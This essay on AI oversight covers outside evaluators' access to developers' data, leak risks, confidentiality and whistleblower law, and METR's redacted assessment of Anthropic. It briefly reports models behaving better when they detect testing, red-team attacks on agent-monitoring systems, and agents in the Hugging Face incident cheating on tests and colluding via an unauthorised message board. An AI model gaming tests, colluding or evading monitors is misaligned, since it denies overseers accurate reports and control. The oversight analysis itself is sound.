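A developer that wants overseers to work for days or weeks can lend them laptops on which it controls the software, limits which files each person can open, and logs what they do. Charnock and colleagues list similar measures that other industries use with auditors, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically. OpenAI supplied laptops to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who reviewed thousands of logs, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

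An overseer with a searchable collection of documents can compare a test report with its earlier drafts and find out who knew about a bad result and when, but only if the developer put the relevant documents in the collection.

An intruder who breaks into the overseer's own email won't find the developer's files there, and the developer can disable a lost machine. An access log won't stop someone from photographing the screen, but it helps trace a leak afterwards. It also shows the developer which files interest the overseer. The developer can limit this exposure by letting its security staff read the log and keeping it from the team under review.

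### Queries on the developer's servers

Documents record only tests already run. An evaluator can run new ones by sending questions to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator can try better instructions, repeat a test hundreds of times or use a version of the model without safeguards.

An API can expose some of the model's internal activity too. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this deeper access because some models can detect when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. A deceptive model could then look harmless in every answer an evaluator reads.

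This arrangement prevents simple theft of the weights, but Charnock and colleagues describe two remaining risks. An evaluator who sees a model's probabilities for possible next words may be able to work out its size and structure, and a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. The developer can limit and record the evaluator's queries, but it can then read them and could train its next model to do well on them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, might one day hide the queries from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Such tools are currently too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

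### Working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators can test whether a company's safeguards work in practice. METR lists two projects from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both projects found new vulnerabilities, which a written description of the systems would probably not have revealed.

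Anthropic has since made a broader arrangement with METR. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов (2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work.

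The comparison with the risk teams makes "employee-like access" much more precise. It should give the evaluators what Anthropic's own staff need to do a similar job, without revealing every commercial secret. But if managers keep a project from the risk teams, evaluators with the same access won't find it either, unless somebody tells them.

Evaluators who work only from documents learn much less. Five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that predated the arrangement. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more inside evidence, but Anthropic redacted most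 of what METR had found most informative.

A developer worried about leaks could have its own employees escort an embedded team. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely escort outside inspectors. An escort could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or walking into a meeting about an unrelated secret, although if the evaluator uses a company laptop, its logs already record much of what an escort would see. But an engineer who thinks a colleague rigged a safety test is unlikely to say so in front of a company escort. Escorts would do less harm if they monitored equipment and restricted rooms but stayed out of interviews.

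### The access levels proposed in January 2026

Two papers from January 2026 propose levels that developers and overseers could use when negotiating access. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL), which combine access to the model with information about it. Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels (AAL), which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What it involves | Suggested use |
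|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier AI |
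| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An evaluator with AL3 access to a model could still be unable to tell whether the developer follows its own safety policy, because the policy depends on people and records outside the model. If the overseer has to judge the company as a whole, a contract that promises AL3 should also cover interviews and internal documents.

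Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match three phrases in the EU's code of practice, which defines "appropriate" access as best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. An evaluator could use this reading to argue that a developer is offering too little access, but it doesn't bind the European Commission.

Even at higher levels, not every auditor has to see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. Very few people would then read the material itself, but the auditors would have to trust the system, which is hard if the developer being audited built it.

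### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried something close to embedded evaluation with the Chinese firm Huawei. BT, the country's largest telephone company, began using Huawei equipment in the mid-2000s. Many officials feared that the Chinese government might use it to spy on British networks or disrupt them. In 2010 Huawei agreed with the British government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its engineers, who needed a high-level government clearance. They examined the source code of products that Huawei sold to British networks.

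In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and in 2014 set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters.

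In its first three annual reports, the board was satisfied that the centre's work kept the risks to national security under control. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance. Its 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them old and with known flaws. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators in 2018. The board found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. It also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

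The engineers could not confirm that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks, so a clean review would have proved little about the installed equipment. Networks run a program built from the source code, and Huawei's build process was so inconsistent that the centre could not reliably produce a matching copy.

An evaluator who tests an AI model through an API may be testing a different version from the one the company will release. An embedded evaluator could watch the developer compute a hash of the weights during the test and again at release. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same, though the filters and instructions around the model may still have changed.

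In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new US sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips, which officials thought would make its future products too hard to check.

No leak of Huawei's code from Banbury has become public, which is good evidence that outsiders can examine a company's most valuable secrets for years. The centre's record also suggests that examiners on a company's payroll can report its failings bluntly if an outside body oversees them and publishes what they find. But the centre could not make Huawei fix its software. The board had to repeat its complaints, and the network operators had to manage the flaws in the meantime.

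### Overseers as targets

Attackers may find it easier to steal from an overseer than from a developer, as two attacks on METR in 2026 illustrate. Before the March attack, a researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page written with AI help. A flaw in the page silently disabled the login check. Someone found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models, and got it. METR (2026) estimates that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of model time and because the account had no spending limit, since the developer had provided the credit for free.

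The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the thief couldn't reach any through the server. METR had less protection in the May incident. Its public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished data from a database. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, had probed the same part of the site but apparently never found the bug. After a tip-off about the attackers, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

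METR sorts data into four categories and puts model architectures, training methods and release dates in the highest. The unpublished answers of private models and the keys to models without safeguards come one step lower. METR says the scheme is simplified, and the order makes sense for an organisation that has promised to keep its partners' business secrets. But a successful virology transcript is much more useful than a release date to a thief who wants to hurt people. A developer that shares such a transcript should ask the evaluator to give it the strongest protection available, whatever its usual category.

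Attackers target developers too. A large developer can spend far more on security than METR, but it has many more employees and suppliers for an attacker to try. The system a finding is stored in may therefore matter more than the company that holds it. An intruder who got into only a developer's email and chat systems could read a transcript that an employee had pasted into a message, but not one kept with the model weights. Board papers need the same care, because companies often distribute them through outside software.

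### What need-to-know can hide

Need-to-know rules limit the damage from a theft because each person holds little sensitive information. At METR, only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers, and all staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions. They also learn that saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal information, because refusing to comment on the next model would then suggest that METR does have access to it.

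But if each evaluator sees only a small part of the evidence, a serious problem can look like a series of minor ones. Suppose eight evaluators each read 25 transcripts, and each finds one in which the model seems to have failed on purpose. If ordinary mistakes look like this in about 1 percent of transcripts, they alone would give each evaluator about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one, so each might reasonably ignore it. Someone who could see all 200 transcripts would find eight suspicious ones, and ordinary mistakes alone would produce eight or more only about once in 1,000 times.

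Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned about extremists at American flight schools, agents in Minnesota had detained a suspicious flight student, and the CIA knew that a suspected al-Qaeda member held a US visa. Nobody put these facts together in time. Secrecy was only part of the reason, but the commission that investigated the attacks criticised need-to-know rules for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

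The US government then shared information more widely, which also caused problems. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a database that the State Department had opened to many military users and gave them to WikiLeaks.

A developer can unintentionally hide a pattern from investigators by choosing which period or files count as relevant. During the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, even though each ran in its own isolated environment. An investigator with only one agent's transcript might have seen it cheating on a test but missed the scale of the cooperation. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. If the agents had started to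 cooperate in smaller ways in June, the investigators could easily have missed it. OpenAI did extend the planned two days of work at its offices, letting the investigators return twice when the data proved too limited.

Some patterns are visible only to someone who can see inside several companies. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents misbehaved. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

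A developer could keep most of the benefit of need-to-know rules by giving one or two overseers a broad view with little detail. They would see a list of every dangerous-capability test and serious incident, with its date, its main result and the names of the people who hold the details. The list should include projects that the company's own risk team doesn't know about. If several entries seemed related, the overseers could ask for the transcripts behind them. An intruder could use the list to identify exactly which files to steal, so the overseers should read it in a supervised room, even if they normally work on company laptops.

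## Confidentiality duties and what overseers may tell the public

An overseer who has read a developer's list of tests and some of the test transcripts may decide that the public should know about one of the tests. But directors, trustees, advisers and evaluators usually have some duty of confidentiality, and many of the laws that lift such duties were written with employees in mind.

### What keeps an overseer silent

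A director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the company's secrets. The board as a whole decides what the company publishes, so a director who loses a vote on a model's release has no general right to take the test results to a newspaper.

In theory, trustees have more freedom to speak publicly. Anthropic's trust exists to protect the company's mission, so a trustee could argue that hiding a grave danger would betray the trust's purpose. But the trustees' information agreement with the company probably requires confidentiality.

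Confidentiality agreements set the duties of evaluators and advisers. These agreements usually cover everything the company discloses in confidence, so they can stop an evaluator from revealing a bad score that trade-secret law might not protect. Evaluators also restrict what their own staff may disclose. METR's policy has six levels of confidentiality, covering its funding and its relationships with developers as well as unreleased models.

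Trade-secret law applies alongside the contract. Someone who publishes a secret they had a duty to keep can face a court order and a claim for damages. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets is narrower, because it requires an intent to benefit economically someone other than the owner. A person who publishes a warning is therefore unlikely to commit that crime. Publishing classified material, however, can be a crime whatever the motive.

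### Whistleblower laws and people who are not employees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a danger. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes independent directors, trustees, advisers and contracted evaluators. If an Anthropic risk analyst and a METR evaluator read the same transcript and both report a danger to the state's attorney general, the Act protects only the analyst.

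The omission looks deliberate, because California's vetoed SB 1047 defined "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, so people there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

Several other laws do reach outsiders:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
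|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on critical risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and some individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
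| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected breach of the law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors and volunteers | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |

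The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most useful American rule for an outside overseer, but it has two gaps. It protects against trade-secret claims and doesn't mention breach of contract, although a court may refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting a crime. It also applies only to reports of a suspected violation of the law. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, so an evaluator who merely thinks the company has misjudged a risk may have no immunity.

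Under SB 53, any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. But an incident is generally something that has already gone wrong, such as a death after a model escapes its developer's control, so an alarming score on a virology test wouldn't count. The Act also doesn't override any confidentiality agreement that the person reporting has signed.

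None of the American rules in the table expressly protects someone who goes to the press. They also do little to stop a developer from refusing to invite an evaluation firm back, which is the retaliation the firm has most reason to fear.

Overseers can also inform officials in public, if they say only what they are free to disclose. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about AI agents' misbehaviour in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A private confidentiality agreement is not normally a valid reason to refuse a congressional subpoena. A subpoenaed witness bound by such an agreement should ask for a closed session, because members of Congress can't be sued or prosecuted for what they reveal in a hearing.

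### Resigning

Overseers who resign are still bound by any duty of confidentiality, but their resignation can alert the public that something is wrong. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the law requires the company to describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days and attach any letter the director wrote about it.

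In 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from the board of the computer maker HP to protest against an investigation into leaks, in which investigators had obtained directors' phone records under false pretences. HP announced his departure without giving the reason. Perkins pressed the company to correct the record, and in 2007 the SEC found that HP should have disclosed the disagreement.

This rule now covers Anthropic's directors because the company listed its shares in November 2026. It doesn't cover Anthropic's trustees or the directors of private companies. A director who plans to use the rule should write the resignation letter carefully, because the company may have to publish it. For example, a director could write "I resigned because the board approved a release against the advice of its biology experts", which would inform the public while revealing very little that an attacker could use.

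### Redaction as the compromise

Redaction is the usual compromise between silence and full publication. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concerns behind it permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

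New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, including on redactions and records. The version its legislature first passed was stricter. It would have let the attorney general request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required, and the developer would have had to keep the unredacted text for as long as it offered the model, plus five years.

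The record-keeping rule lets an investigator check later whether a redaction was honest. But it applies only to text that a developer wrote and then removed, so a company can avoid it by never putting the evidence in the document. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

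What outside evaluators can publish depends on their contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Some older terms gave the company complete control. For example, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication and redact anything. It made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers knew this only because the reviewers were able to say so.

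Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the private talks, both companies sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Another person pointed out that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risk.

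According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish, while it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

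Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to defend. If a firm misunderstands a model, Anthropic can correct the errors by commenting on a draft. It needs a right of approval only to stop a report that the firm still believes is right after reading those comments.

A week later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may criticise the cuts publicly. Under the approach METR had published on 14 October, it can tell readers whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed.

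That last right matters more than it may seem. In 2025 OpenAI redacted details from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and parts of a checklist of assurances. Sato, replying to a reader for METR, listed what was missing and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. A reader who trusted METR could therefore largely ignore the gaps, but METR could not give the same assurance in November 2026.

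### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

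Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though it could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models or receive access to them. METR was therefore assessing the company's records, much as a financial auditor does.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

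| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Index, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fitted the data about equally well |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |

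The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

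METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the training run.

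AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it omits the range of 1.3 to 3 and the fact that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, not just the narrow categories announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions but had to omit most of its best evidence.

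METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. This is good practice because readers can at least see which arguments lack published support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

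Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

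The reason for these cuts is plausible. If the evidence shows which methods make research faster, publishing it could speed up every competitor, and people who worry about fast progress should dislike that too. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company would have wanted most of these cuts even if it had no safety concerns. Nobody independent of both METR and Anthropic appears to have checked whether each cut was necessary.

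### The two versions of the August report

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) accordingly told investors that the company didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

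The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

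Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of the August report would have thought the company was below the threshold, but its own staff considered it a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

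SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it probably falls well within that exception. Leaving out the doubt is still a fault in a document meant to inform people about risk. The public learned of the omission about twelve weeks later, and only because an outsider had read both versions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

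### What a reader can infer

METR's conclusions depend on unpublished evidence to different degrees. The estimate of the pace has fairly good public support, since the published index gives 1.9 and the overall judgment is about 2. If METR reported honestly, the unpublished evidence can't have strongly contradicted the index. The claim that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration has much less public support, and the conclusions about bottlenecks have almost none.

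How far to believe a conclusion without its evidence depends on the evaluator. Suppose that the public evidence leaves a reader thinking there is an even chance that a claim is true. An evaluator who has seen everything then says it is. If this evaluator would say so 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, the reader's confidence should rise to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82 percent.

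A reader who suspects the evaluator is biased towards alarm might think it would make the same statement 60 percent of the time even if the claim were false. The statement then raises the reader's confidence in the claim only to 60 percent. METR's critics could reason this way, since they think its donors' fears influence it. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and bias seldom leads people to a conclusion that surprises them.

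*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that readers shouldn't have to make such guesses. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay says outsiders should be able to form their own view of difficult scientific questions, even though they must trust evaluators not to lie. Published evidence also exposes weak or overly friendly evaluators, and lets companies learn from one another's safety methods.

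The argument is weakest on the last benefit, because publication spreads methods for speeding up research just as well as methods for monitoring agents. Developers should therefore publish as much evidence as they can about safeguards. They have a better case for redacting the causes of rapid progress than for hiding how much research has sped up, since competitors would learn from the latter that a faster pace is possible but not how to achieve it.

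A conclusion alone can be enough for some decisions. Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment, but inferred from the public one and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed its threshold. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

If a decision depends on the redacted evidence, someone else needs to read it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A second evaluator would be quicker and less likely to leak, and could say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion and whether each redaction was necessary. The contract could also set a date for reviewing the redactions, since a research method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, though instructions for making a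 virus will remain unsafe to publish.

### When the public is in danger and the evidence is hazardous

Suppose an evaluator finds transcripts in which a new model guides a novice through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. Management thinks the result is a fluke and plans to release the model in ten days. The evaluator believes people could die, but publishing the transcripts would make the instructions public.

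The evaluator should first put the objection in writing to the board's safety committee, whose members can read the transcripts and may be able to stop the release. This does little to spread the dangerous information and creates a record that the directors received a warning. If the committee doesn't act, the evaluator can show the contract to a lawyer and then approach officials. The first message to officials should contain no technical detail, because an ordinary government inbox isn't secure enough for instructions for making a virus.

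The law protects this second step only in some cases. If the company has publicly called the model safe while its own tests show otherwise, the evaluator can report a suspected breach of SB 53 and claim trade-secret immunity. But if the company has honestly disclosed the result and disagrees with the evaluator about what it means, there may be no breach to report. Before starting work, an evaluator should therefore ask for a clause that permits confidential reports to named agencies about any serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

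Going public is harder to justify, but a public warning can leave out the evidence. "We advised against this release because of biological risk" is enough for newspapers, customers and legislators to start asking questions. An evaluator with METR's terms could probably publish that sentence, but an adviser under an ordinary confidentiality agreement would risk a lawsuit by doing so.

A public warning about a dangerous capability does little harm before the model's release, because attackers can't use the model yet. After release, attackers can learn from the warning which product to try. Publishing it may still be right if the developer could withdraw the model and refuses to, but overseers should tell officials first and give them a short time to act.

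The best argument for releasing the evidence is that companies can easily dismiss a warning without proof. A 1984 English case gives this argument some support. Two former employees of Lion Laboratories, which made police breath-testing machines, gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the paper to use them despite the duty of confidence, because innocent drivers might be convicted. But those documents couldn't help anyone hurt people, and the public needed them to challenge the machines.

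The public can't protect itself by reading a transcript that explains how to make a virus, and a specialist can confirm that the transcript is genuine without publishing it. The EU's whistleblower directive sets a similar limit. It can protect people who go public about an imminent danger if they report a breach of the laws it covers. But it lifts their duty of confidentiality only for information they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal the breach, and the method for making a virus would hardly ever meet that test.

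The case for telling the public can be stronger for a cyber finding, because users who know which program is vulnerable can switch it off. They need only the program's name, not the steps of the attack.
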